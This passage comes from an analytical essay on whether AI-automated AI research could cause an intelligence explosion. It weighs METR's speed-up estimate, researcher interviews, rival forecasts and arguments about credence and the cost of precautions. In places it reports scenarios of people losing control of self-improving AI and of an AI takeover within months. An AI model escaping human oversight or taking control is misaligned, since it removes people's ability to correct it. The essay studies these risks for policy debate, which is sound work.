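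METR's assessment, six weeks later, made Naam's claim about acceleration much harder to defend, at least for Anthropic. If AI makes progress there about 1.7 times as fast, it adds about 70%, far more than the 25% that a loop of strength 0.2 would add in the long run. In the same simple model, a lasting 1.7-fold speed-up would need a strength of about 0.4, which is above Naam's estimate but still well below the threshold. The comparison is rough, because some of the speed-up may be a temporary jump. Naam's other premises hold up better. Anthropic's bottleneck in code review supports the point about diminishing returns, and the flat number of experiments at OpenAI is at least consistent with a weak loop.

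The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on the blog Noahpinion, was agnostic. He thought the case necessarily rested on many assumptions. He also doubted that the dispute mattered much in practice, because AI is improving so quickly that it will probably become superhuman at most things with or without an explosion. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that better data could change the conclusion.

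### What the data would look like if an explosion were near

Both views are compatible with large amounts of AI-written code. They differ more about how the figures will change over the next year.

| Measurement | If an explosion were near | If it were not | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of model improvement | The speed-up keeps growing, to three or four times and beyond | It stays near two, or falls back after a jump | 1.9 times at Anthropic, or 1.4 with all developers' models |
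| Length of tasks AI can do | The doubling time keeps getting shorter | It holds steady or lengthens | Three to four months since 2024 |
| Kinds of research task | The weakest catch up with the strongest | A few remain far behind and set the pace | 25% to 79% success at OpenAI |
| Use of experiments | Each unit of compute yields more progress | AI use soars while results level off | Experiments per OpenAI researcher nearly flat |
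| Staff and chips | Progress accelerates even when they stop growing | Acceleration stops when they stop growing | Not yet observed |

The pace of model improvement supports the first view, though the record on experiments weakly supports the second. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but a speed-up that continued for several more generations of models would be stronger evidence.

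Waiting for that evidence is risky. In the growth model's example of fully automated research, the speed-up grows from 2.3-fold, which could easily be mistaken for a one-time jump, to elevenfold in just over six months.

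## Who takes the scenario seriously, and who does not?

Specialists who look at the same figures reach very different conclusions about an intelligence explosion. Few legislators or company directors can check a growth model, so most have to decide whose judgement to trust.

### What 25 AI researchers said

The most detailed evidence about researchers' opinions comes from interviews that Field and colleagues held in August and September 2025. They invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to talk for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at the companies that build the leading models, and four used to. Nine were academics, including five PhD students. The other five worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofit organisations.

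Field's team found seven of the 25 participants by searching the literature for terms such as "intelligence explosion", and eight through workshops at two large machine-learning conferences. The remaining ten came through personal contacts and recommendations. To avoid hearing only one side, the team asked early participants to suggest people who might disagree with them.

Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other AI risk worse by speeding up progress. In 17 interviews, participants worried that laws, institutions and human understanding would fall behind. Only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively, though elsewhere the paper reports that only one rejected the possibility.

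Yet participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 of the 25 interviews. At least 11 people must therefore have ranked the risk among the worst while doubting that growth would be explosive. The two views are compatible, partly because the study defined automation broadly, to include any AI that contributes meaningfully to building leading models. Such systems could cause serious trouble without causing explosive growth.

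Compute was the most commonly mentioned constraint, coming up in 11 interviews, while data came up in five. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. One PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while AI models tend to learn what is typical. Two others thought AI systems could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad.

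The sample probably overstates how seriously researchers take the subject. Only 14% of those invited took part, and people who dismiss the idea had little reason to spend an hour on the study. Field and colleagues found some participants through contacts at a training programme for AI safety researchers, which also funded the study. The first author alone drew up the categories for the answers, and Claude sorted some answers into them, including how participants ranked the risk. The study is more useful for the reasons participants gave than for estimating how many researchers hold each view, and Field and colleagues make no claim about AI researchers in general.

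### How companies and universities explain each other

Company and university researchers differed considerably in their opinions. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs. All the company researchers had considered the scenario and said their colleagues discussed it regularly, with encouragement from management. One PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about it.

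Company researchers attributed the gap to experience. One said people inside the companies remembered the objections from two and four years earlier and had seen them turn out false. Others blamed academic culture. A professor agreed that scepticism was a habit in universities, and a PhD student said anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher thought academics also feared losing their funding.

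More sceptical participants pointed out that companies answer to investors instead of peer reviewers, and so have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do. Company researchers added that strong believers tend to leave universities for the companies, which would produce a divide in opinion between the two even if nobody changed their mind.

All these explanations could be true at once, and none of them helps to establish whether r is above 1. But hiring can't explain why people who already worked at the companies would change their minds, and there are signs that some have. Geoffrey Hinton said in a post on 3 October 2026 that the idea of an intelligence explosion was old, but that many researchers at the frontier had only recently come to believe it could happen soon. Dong Jing (2026) reported the post on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. This is one person's impression, though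 Hinton is well placed to form it.

Opinion may also differ by region. A professor in China told Field's team that people there mostly thought an explosion was impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies cared more about making money from applications. European participants also described more scepticism at home than in Silicon Valley. These reports come from a handful of people, but they are consistent with Noah Smith (2026), who writes in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco centres on this kind of event.

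### The largest survey is from 2023

Surveys of AI researchers at large suggest a more even split, but they are now dated. The largest is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), for which Katja Grace and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. They asked some of these researchers how likely this argument was to be broadly correct: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. A little over half gave it an even chance or better, and the rest thought it unlikely. Earlier rounds in 2016 and 2022 had produced a similar split.

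This question is harder to agree with than the one about AI progress alone, because it concerns technology in general, which also depends on laboratories and factories. A researcher could answer "unlikely" and still expect several years' worth of AI progress in a single year. It is easier to agree with in another respect, because it assumes that AI already does nearly all the research. The respondents answered before reasoning models existed and before AI wrote most of the code at leading companies.

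### "AI as Normal Technology" against AI 2027

Two publications from April 2025 have come to represent the two sides of the public debate. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors, is a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then research at a leading company and reaches superintelligence within a year. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is an essay by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, and they expect AI to transform society over decades.

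Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI brings benefits and harms when people deploy it, not when a company develops it, and that people can intervene at many steps in between. A hospital, for example, needs years to test and approve a new system. Many limits on what AI can do therefore lie outside the AI system, and it can't remove them by improving its own design.

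*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* team at the AI Futures Project, argues that the most aggressive users determine how fast a technology spreads, and the most cautious ones hardly matter. Hospitals were failing to adopt purpose-built prediction tools, but one study found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. More importantly, only a few AI companies have to adopt AI quickly for an intelligence explosion to happen. These companies face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone and already use their own models.

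The two sides also disagree about how fast AI systems can learn from the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of self-driving cars. In principle, better cars gather better data, which is then used to improve the cars, but this loop took more than two decades because developers could not safely put large numbers of unproven cars on the road. The reply was that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay came from the software's inefficient learning, and that efficiency could improve.

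On this point, each side is right about a different activity. The car example is weak evidence about how fast AI research could go, because a failed training experiment wastes some computing time, while a failed driving experiment can kill someone. It is much better evidence about how quickly the results could change medicine or transport.

Self-improvement took up only a small part of Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay, though the *AI 2027* team calls it the key point of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that the number of AI papers was doubling in less than two years, but doubted that ideas were advancing as quickly. Most of the field had used the same basic design, the transformer, for most of a decade, and research on other fields suggests that it is harder for new ideas to catch on when there are more papers. They expected AI's part in AI research to grow gradually, with no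 single moment at which self-improvement begins. The *AI 2027* team agreed that there would be no such moment, but pointed out that smooth progress can still be very fast.

In November 2025, members of both teams published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. They agreed that nobody had yet solved the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend, and that companies should be more open about their work. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

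Narayanan has since given self-improvement more weight. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their thesis would hold even if AI learned to improve itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a sharp break with the past, and gave recursive self-improvement as one possible cause. Narayanan thought people should take the possibility seriously but was "not particularly losing sleep over it".

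Narayanan explained why in a note that September. Anthropic had just reported how much research its models could do with light supervision, and some readers took this as a sign that an explosion was near. He objected that they were skipping several steps. People can delegate a task without automating it, and can automate every task without automating the whole process. An automated process may not bring faster progress, and faster progress may not become self-sustaining.

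Narayanan's main precedent was software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers, and the benefits to users are unclear. Narayanan expects something similar in research, with people keeping the hard-to-specify work between well-defined tasks. If every company relies on similar models, their ideas may also become more alike. Narayanan regards the remaining human bottleneck as essential for keeping control, and considers a research loop with no people in it a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of compute.

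METR's assessment of Anthropic, published that November, weakens one part of this argument because it suggests that automation has already sped up progress there, but it doesn't show that people are about to become unnecessary. The two camps now disagree more about how close a closed loop is, and how much its effects would depend on the outside world, than about whether it would be dangerous.

### A year of changing forecasts

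Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, changed their forecasts several times in 2026. In February, their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on measurable predictions at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, which they later raised to about 75% as more data came in. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI coder that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers shifted from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) barely changed the forecasts.

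METR's report on Anthropic then led Lifland and colleagues to forecast much earlier dates. In November, they all forecast that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI would probably replace human AI researchers at some point in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had thought there was only a 50% chance of it before 2029. Their methods give dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. Much of the change depends on METR's guess about how much AI contributed to the recent acceleration, and outsiders can't check that guess.

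Other people also changed their views. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. The same round-up has a section headed "There Are Many Skeptics". The trade press mostly covered the first group. For example, the headline of Croxton (2026), *'I was seriously wrong'*, says that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year".

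### The September warning

The idea reached a much wider audience on 28 September 2026, when Chan and colleagues published their paper on automated AI research. Readers paid attention largely because of who wrote it. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reported that Chan and colleagues wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper doesn't commit OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft to anything.

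The paper warns of three dangers. AI could advance faster than society can adapt, people could lose control of AI systems as they do less of the research themselves, and a government or company with a large lead could escape the checks on its power. Viruses and vaccines illustrate the first danger. AI might speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time.

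The paper is more cautious than some accounts of it. It describes the evidence as preliminary and allows that AI might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman at everything, which would give society more time. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026), an Axios article, reports the paper as saying that self-improving models "will create" an explosion, when the paper says only that they could. The article adds further down that the authors consider an explosion far from certain.

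The wider argument about AI risk was becoming personal. The psychologist Steven Pinker turned down a public debate with Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, and published his reasons for thinking AI may not be so dangerous. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander responded to these arguments but also called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable".

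### Are companies promoting the idea for gain?

Some critics see a commercial motive. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) calls the intelligence explosion one of the promises of the AI boom. METR published its assessment two weeks before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, and the company hoped its valuation would reach $1.4 trillion. Salvaggio also notes that Anthropic had commissioned the assessment and that METR has close ties to the industry.

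AI companies do have a financial motive to exaggerate, because investors will pay more for a company if they think its models are about to take over the most valuable research in the industry. This is a reason to discount claims that only the company can check, such as how much of the recent acceleration is due to AI. The charge of exaggeration has less force against METR's finding of a twofold speed-up, since METR gave a range that went as low as 1.3.

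Hype is a poor explanation for the idea itself, since Good published the argument in 1965, when nobody had an AI product to sell. Four of the September paper's 22 authors list a position at OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, and a fifth, Dawn Song, also works for Meta. The other 17 list no AI company. The paper proposes that governments impose reporting duties and outside audits on the leading companies. That makes promotion a less likely motive, although large companies can sometimes cope with such rules better than their smaller rivals.

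The philosopher Dan Williams, who defends a moderate scepticism about AI, also writes that it would be wrong to dismiss the believers as charlatans, partly because they include AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records (Williams, 2026, *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*).

### Whose forecasts have come true?

Outsiders can judge the forecasters by those records as well as by their motives. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027*, they found that measurable progress in 2025 had been slower than the scenario predicted, though most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that AI coding agents had improved faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. The forecasters graded themselves, but they had published their predictions beforehand, so other people can check the results.

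Kokotajlo also has a longer forecasting record. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about almost everything else, call the technical predictions in his 2021 essay about 2026 "eerily accurate".

A good record of this kind should count for something, especially on how soon AI will be able to do a researcher's job, but it is a much weaker guide to what would happen after that. Benchmark scores had been rising quickly for years, and a forecaster could do well by expecting that to continue. An intelligence explosion would change the trend through a feedback loop that nobody has yet seen running without people. Forecasters who put r at 0.7 and others who put it at 1.7 could have made the same correct predictions about benchmarks.

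Suppose a company director puts the chance of full automation by 2030 at 30%, and the chance that an intelligence explosion would follow at 40%, which makes the overall chance 12%. If Kokotajlo's forecasting record persuades the director to raise the chance of automation to 60%, the overall chance doubles to 24%, even though that record is not evidence about whether an explosion would follow. A good record of forecasting benchmarks can therefore make an explosion seem considerably more likely without settling the dispute between Thorstad and Ord, or between Naam and METR.

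Success in one kind of forecast doesn't always carry over to another, either. Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about AI's effects on society were mostly wrong even in direction, as he later conceded to one of the "normal technology" authors. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such effects are harder to predict than the technology, because they also depend on how people respond to it.

The closest thing to a direct test is a forecast of how much AI would speed up AI progress. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of the *AI 2027* team's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. The team reads METR's report as showing that this happened at Anthropic, so on this question even forecasters who expected rapid progress underestimated it.

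## Why do people who find the argument strong hesitate to act on it?

Suppose three AI researchers read the case for an intelligence explosion, can't find a mistake in it, and carry on as before. One has fallen for clever arguments before and doesn't trust this one. Another believes it, but works for a company whose rivals would keep going if it stopped. The last is afraid of looking foolish. Only the researcher who distrusts clever arguments has a reason to think an explosion less likely. The one with rivals may be right to carry on even if an explosion is quite likely. The fear of looking foolish explains why the last researcher doesn't act, but it isn't a good reason not to.

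### Who has to prove what?

The most formal reason for keeping credence low is Thorstad's principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Thorstad calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low prior probability, meaning its probability before considering the evidence offered for it. Believers in an intelligence explosion therefore have to do more than show that very fast growth is physically possible or that a few considerations point towards it. Thorstad thinks credence should stay low until they offer "many excellent reasons" to expect it.

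Most people would accept that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagree about how extraordinary the claims about AI are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to found the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, accepted the principle in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). But he argued that the arrival within a few decades of AI powerful enough to bring about a radically different future is "not as extraordinary a claim as one might think". One of his reasons, given in Marginal Revolution's *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), is that the simplest extrapolations of economic growth already imply a singularity this century, or at least a new kind of growth. This reason is shaky, because the 1960 forecast of an infinite population in 2026 was a similar extrapolation.

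A better reply is that how unlikely an intelligence explosion seems before looking at the evidence depends on how it is defined. The claim that several years of AI progress might happen in one year is much less extraordinary than the vast growth in intelligence that Thorstad disputes, and its defenders have provided some of the evidence it needs. METR found a probable twofold speed-up at Anthropic, which falls short of an explosion but makes a threefold pace a smaller leap than it was when Thorstad's paper appeared in 2024.

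In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport makes a similar demand for evidence. He says he will start worrying about Tyrannosaurus paddocks once someone convinces him that we are close to cloning dinosaurs. That condition is reasonable, but the evidence he gave is out of date. He wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce much beyond basic demonstrations, but by May 2026 Claude was writing most of the code that Anthropic approved. Claude still can't design its own successor, but a sceptic now needs a different reason to think that it won't.

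An unproven claim may still be fairly likely. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who was agnostic about an intelligence explosion, argued this in *No nonsense* (Haggstrom, 2013) against David Sumpter, who had called the idea nonsense. As Häggström understood him, Sumpter reasoned that an explosion was many times harder to achieve than a robot that could stay upright in a gust of wind, so it must be many times less likely. Häggström answered with the example of a half marathon that he had finished in all 16 of his attempts. Running the whole course is many times harder than running the first 500 metres, yet he put his chance of finishing at 97% and his chance of reaching 500 metres at 99.5%. Sumpter replied that he had never called an explosion very unlikely and had said only that discussing it made no sense without better data.

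Häggström also warned against concluding from "nobody has established this" that "there is no reason to take it seriously". Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers, for example, removes a reason for believing in an explosion. A reader who thought an explosion 5% likely before hearing Chalmers's argument, and then accepts the criticism, should return to about 5%, not zero.

### When a convincing argument is weak evidence

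Scott Alexander described a more personal reason for doubt in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). As a young man he read the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and was convinced. The rebuttals then made him feel stupid for believing Velikovsky, and the replies to the rebuttals changed his mind again. He stopped going back and forth only after reading other fringe historians, who were almost as persuasive but contradicted one another about, for example, whether Noah's Flood was a memory of the fall of Atlantis or of a change in the Earth's orbit. Since some of these theories had to be false and all of them seemed proven, Alexander decided that he was gullible about ancient history and would believe the professors. He wrote that if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, how convincing an argument sounds "provides no evidence either way".

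Most people are probably better judges than that, so a convincing argument should move them a little. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 startling claims are true, and that a reader meets a seemingly faultless argument for 45 of the true claims and 570 of the 950 false ones. Only 45 of these 615 claims are true, so hearing such an argument should raise the reader's credence in a claim from 5% to about 7%. For a better judge, who was convinced of the same 45 true claims but only 95 of the false ones, it should rise to about 32%.

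The table repeats the calculation for other starting points. In every case, 90% of the true claims come with an argument that seems faultless to the reader.

| Credence before the argument | If 10% of false claims seem proven | If 60% do | If 90% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 1.5% | 1% |
| 5% | 32% | 7% | 5% |
| 50% | 90% | 60% | 50% |

The last column shows Alexander's situation, in which the argument changes nothing. But in the bottom row, a person who starts at 50% and ignores the argument stays at 50%, so distrusting arguments doesn't by itself justify a low credence. *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that people do differ this much about AI. Some seem to start close to even odds of disaster and want evidence before lowering their estimate, while others start low and want arguments before raising it. The essay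 adds that nobody has a clear way to settle which prior is right.

People who distrust arguments can still use tests. Suppose that each of the 615 claims that seem proven implies a testable prediction, and that 80% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones pass. Then 36 true claims and 114 false ones pass, so a claim that passes is 24% likely to be true. A legislator who can't judge a debate about growth models can therefore still learn from forecasts published in advance, as long as they concern the disputed claim itself and not just what AI systems can do.

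Alexander limited his rule to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knew little about, and in most other matters he trusted his own reasoning. He was glad that some people never learn this kind of helplessness, because only they can discover that something everybody believes is wrong. Anyone who ignores every strange warning will ignore the true ones too. Doctors can disregard exciting new studies because other people are checking them. A voter who ignores the argument for an intelligence explosion is following Alexander's advice, but a government can hardly do the same unless it has somebody checking the argument. Alexander later co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he evidently doesn't think his essay is reason enough to dismiss the subject.

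### The cult at the door

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski used Alexander's essay to argue against fears about AI in his talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016). He asked his audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who spend an hour persuading them that a UFO is coming. The audience could take the "inside view" and judge the visitors' arguments on their merits, or take the "outside view", notice that the visitors live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and conclude that they belong to a cult however good their case sounds.

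Cegłowski thought the arguments for superintelligence were weak on their merits, but he argued in a talk that even people who found them persuasive should hesitate, because the movement around them looked like a religion. He said it promised immortality, multiplied enormous stakes by tiny probabilities, needed money urgently and gave its members more credit for more outlandish ideas. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended the talk in June.

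One of Cegłowski's better arguments on the merits was that Intel's best chip designers, if stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to make a microchip, because their ability depends on the civilisation around them. Matthew Gray answered this and the other points one by one in MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). Gray wrote that AI systems could start with all of humanity's recorded knowledge and copy themselves onto any available computer, so a rack of servers would resemble several villages of Einsteins. Those copies could replace the designers' missing colleagues, but they would still need factories to make chips. A software-driven explosion would avoid this difficulty, at least for a while, because it would use existing chips.

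Cegłowski also called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but inaccessible to experiment "given our current technology". Boing Boing repeated the remark without that qualification. The qualification matters more now than it did in 2016, because researchers have since measured how much AI speeds up work at Anthropic and OpenAI, and have proposed experiments that would narrow the range for r. Those measurements reveal little about whether a superintelligent machine would be dangerous, but they are evidence on whether AI research is speeding itself up.

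Gray objected to the outside view by noting that many people have wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. That is true, though someone who bet against every would-be aviator would have won nearly every earlier bet, so the outside view can be right in most cases and still fail in a rare one that changes the world.

The result also depends on which group the believers are compared with. They might resemble a UFO cult, or they might resemble the physicists in Cegłowski's own opening story, who wondered in 1945 whether an atomic test could set the atmosphere on fire. Those physicists took a bizarre argument about a runaway reaction seriously enough to do the calculation, and they found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski explained that they could trust the answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well.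 Nobody can yet do an equally reliable calculation for AI research, which is a reason for uncertainty rather than for confidence that nothing will happen.

### If better evidence would worry you, why wait?

People often say they will start to worry when they see stronger evidence. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he thinks this is often inconsistent, because a person's credence today should equal the average of the credences they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. He discusses the probability that AI with the wrong goals will cause an existential catastrophe, but his reasoning applies to any probability.

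In Carlsmith's example, a person is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a future model, will be "scary smart". If it is, the person will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. The right credence before seeing the model is

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

Someone who said 10% beforehand, but knew that a scary-smart model was likely and would take them to 50%, should have moved already.

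The same calculation applies to an intelligence explosion. Suppose a company director puts the chance of one at 5%, but would raise it to 30% after seeing AI systems run a company's research for a month without people. If the director thinks there is an even chance of seeing this within three years, that possibility alone contributes 15 percentage points to the average of the director's possible future estimates. So either the 5% is too low or the director doesn't really expect to react so strongly.

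So nobody should think their credence has more than a 50% chance of later doubling, or more than a 10% chance of rising tenfold. Carlsmith imagines a sceptic whose credence stays below one in a thousand until the case for catastrophe appears in a journal such as *Nature*. If there is a 10% chance of such a publication, and it would raise the sceptic's credence above 1%, that credence should already be above one in a thousand.

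Carlsmith found the mistake in his own work. In a 2021 report, he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%. Together, these figures implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI were built. He realised that he would be much more frightened than that if it existed, and soon more than doubled his estimate.

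The rule applies only to the average change, not to the most likely one. Katja Grace gave Carlsmith the example of a boat on a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. The passengers will probably see no sign, and their risk will then rise to 10%. They can predict this rise without having made any mistake. Similarly, someone who thinks full automation of AI research is 60% likely, and would then have a 20% chance of leading to an explosion, should put the chance of an explosion at 12% now and at 20% when automation arrives. But if that person would actually jump to 50% when it arrives, one of the earlier estimates was wrong.

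Future fear can also be misleading. A person with a phobia of flying will think a crash more likely once on board, but shouldn't adopt that estimate in advance. Carlsmith usually trusts his future self, who will know more, but accepts that this is a judgement call. He also warns against demanding consistency in estimates of very small probabilities. Someone might put the chance of a potato becoming president at one in 10^50 and a moment later at one in 10^40, a ten-billion-fold increase, without having learned anything new.

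Better evidence may also reduce worry. *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* points out that if a person gives a danger a 10% chance of being real, finding out the truth would have about a 90% chance of bringing relief. In the 1960s and 1970s, for instance, serious people feared that overpopulation threatened human survival, and in hindsight it did not. The essay argues that dangers that are hard to study stay frightening partly because no such relief arrives. A person can therefore expect to look over-worried in hindsight and still be right to worry now.

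### Believing it and still not acting

Some reasons for inaction have nothing to do with how likely an explosion is. For companies, the most important is the belief that restraint by one of them would change nothing. If a company three months ahead of its nearest rival stops for a year, it loses its lead and delays the most advanced AI by about three months. If the company was already behind, its pause causes no direct delay.

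Field and colleagues' interviews give some evidence of this pressure. In 12 of the 25, participants expected companies to keep to themselves any models that could do AI research, because selling them would help competitors. In ten, participants mentioned financial pressure to release such models. A startup founder said that "holding a model back is expensive" and that companies need to raise another $20 billion every year. These are opinions about how companies will behave, mostly from people who don't run them, but on both views competition will strongly influence the decision.

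The belief that restraint is useless justifies less than people claim. It may be a good reason not to stop alone, but it isn't a reason to avoid measuring how much research AI does, or to oppose a rule that would also bind rivals. If the heads of five companies all believe that stopping alone is useless, all five will carry on, even if each would prefer that everyone stopped.

Belief in an explosion can make the race to build advanced AI worse. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people who expect AI to transform society feel pressure to get there first. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made a similar point in his 1993 argument for a singularity, saying that superintelligent machines would be so valuable that people would do anything to be first. Someone who thinks an explosion is likely might therefore keep quiet for fear of speeding it up. Fisher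 and Severini rely on the history of these ideas rather than measurements of what companies do, so the effect is plausible but unproven.

Acting on the argument also takes time and attention that could go to other problems. Cegłowski feared that his industry was neglecting problems such as surveillance while it speculated about superintelligence. Gray thought that attention to one danger from AI would probably draw attention to others. Neither had data, and both effects could be real.

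Thorstad adds a reason to wait if powerful AI is a long way off. Safety research on today's systems might be useless for later ones, just as research on older logic-based programs might be useless for today's neural networks, and later generations will know more and be richer. This argument was stronger when most forecasts put powerful AI around the middle of the century. If Lifland and Kokotajlo are even roughly right that AI could replace human AI researchers in 2027 or 2028, the work can't be left to later generations.

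Finally, people may accept that an explosion is likely but not know what to do about it. Carlsmith ended his essay with the scene in *Schindler's List* in which Oskar Schindler breaks down because he could have saved more lives. A reader objected that Schindler knew how to use money to save people, and asked who had found a comparable way to help with AI. That is still a fair question for most private citizens. Governments have less excuse, because Chan and colleagues have given them specific proposals, such as reporting requirements and outside audits.

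### Reputations and imagination

Professional risks are different because they affect what people say but not whether it is true. A PhD student told Field's team that academics who raise the subject risk ridicule, and a company researcher thought they also feared losing funding. Professors who stay silent for these reasons may be prudent, but others, such as legislators, will underestimate how many of them are worried. The opposite probably happens at AI companies, where employees gain little by voicing doubts about a scenario that management takes seriously. Both effects are conjecture beyond the 25 people in the study, and nobody knows which is larger.

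The difficulty of feeling an abstract danger is harder to document, and the best account of it is Carlsmith's description of himself. He first heard about the risk from AI in 2013 and later worked on it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. When he thought about nuclear war he pictured charred cities, but when he thought about AI he pictured, uncertainly, "nano-bots". He was convinced intellectually but did not feel the danger, and he met many others in the same state.

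New evidence then affected his feelings even when he had already expected it. A friend had told him that intelligent agents would soon be living in simulations, and he hadn't doubted it. Months later, in April 2023, he read a paper in which 25 AI agents lived in a small simulated town and organised a Valentine's Day party. He immediately felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation.

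Carlsmith used to treat his lack of fear as a sign that the argument might be wrong. He still thinks such feelings can be worth heeding, but he now gives them less weight on this subject, because people are also slow to feel the reality of things they know perfectly well, such as their own mortality. Grace compares the situation to the Second World War, which was abstract in 1935 because it hadn't happened yet. One philosopher's introspection can't show how many people have this difficulty, and the idea that it explains why governments have done so little is a further guess.

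Carlsmith suspects that embarrassment, group loyalty and status do more to stop people changing their minds than bad reasoning about probability does. If he is right, it would help to avoid mocking people who change their minds late, and for more forecasters to revise their estimates in public, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did in 2026.

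## How likely must it be before precautions are worth their cost?

A legislator who has weighed all the doubts may still be unsure whether the chance of an intelligence explosion is 5% or 30%. For many decisions the difference doesn't matter, because the legislator only has to know whether the chance is above the threshold at which a particular measure is worthwhile. That threshold can be 2% for one measure and 40% for another.

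### What the threshold depends on

A simple rule compares the cost of a measure with the harm it should prevent. The measure pays if

p × s × L > C

where p is the probability of the loss, s is the share of the loss that the measure would avoid, L is the size of the loss and C is the cost of the measure. It therefore pays at any probability above C / (s × L). The table gives made-up examples for a loss of 1,000, in the same units as the cost.

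| Measure | Cost | Share of the loss avoided | Pays if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5% | 2% |
| B | 20 | 5% | 40% |
| C | 20 | 40% | 5% |
| D | 60 | 5% | never pays |

There is no single probability at which precautions become justified. Measures A and B are equally effective, but the disaster must be twenty times as likely to justify B. Measure C costs as much as B but requires a probability of only 5%, because it is eight times as effective. Measure D would save only 50 even if the disaster were certain.

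The p in the rule is the probability of the loss, which is lower than the probability of an explosion because an explosion might go well. After looking at Kokotajlo's forecasting record, the company director raised their credence in an explosion from 12% to 24%. If an explosion had a one in four chance of causing a loss of this size, the director's p would rise from 3% to 6%. At both figures, the director should accept measure A and reject measure B. The forecasting record changes the decision only for measure C.

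The least certain number is often s, because nobody has measured how much harm any rule about automated AI research would prevent. If measure A avoided 0.5% of the loss instead of 5%, its threshold would rise from 2% to 20%. Disagreement about whether audits work can therefore matter as much as disagreement about growth models.

### Better safe than sorry

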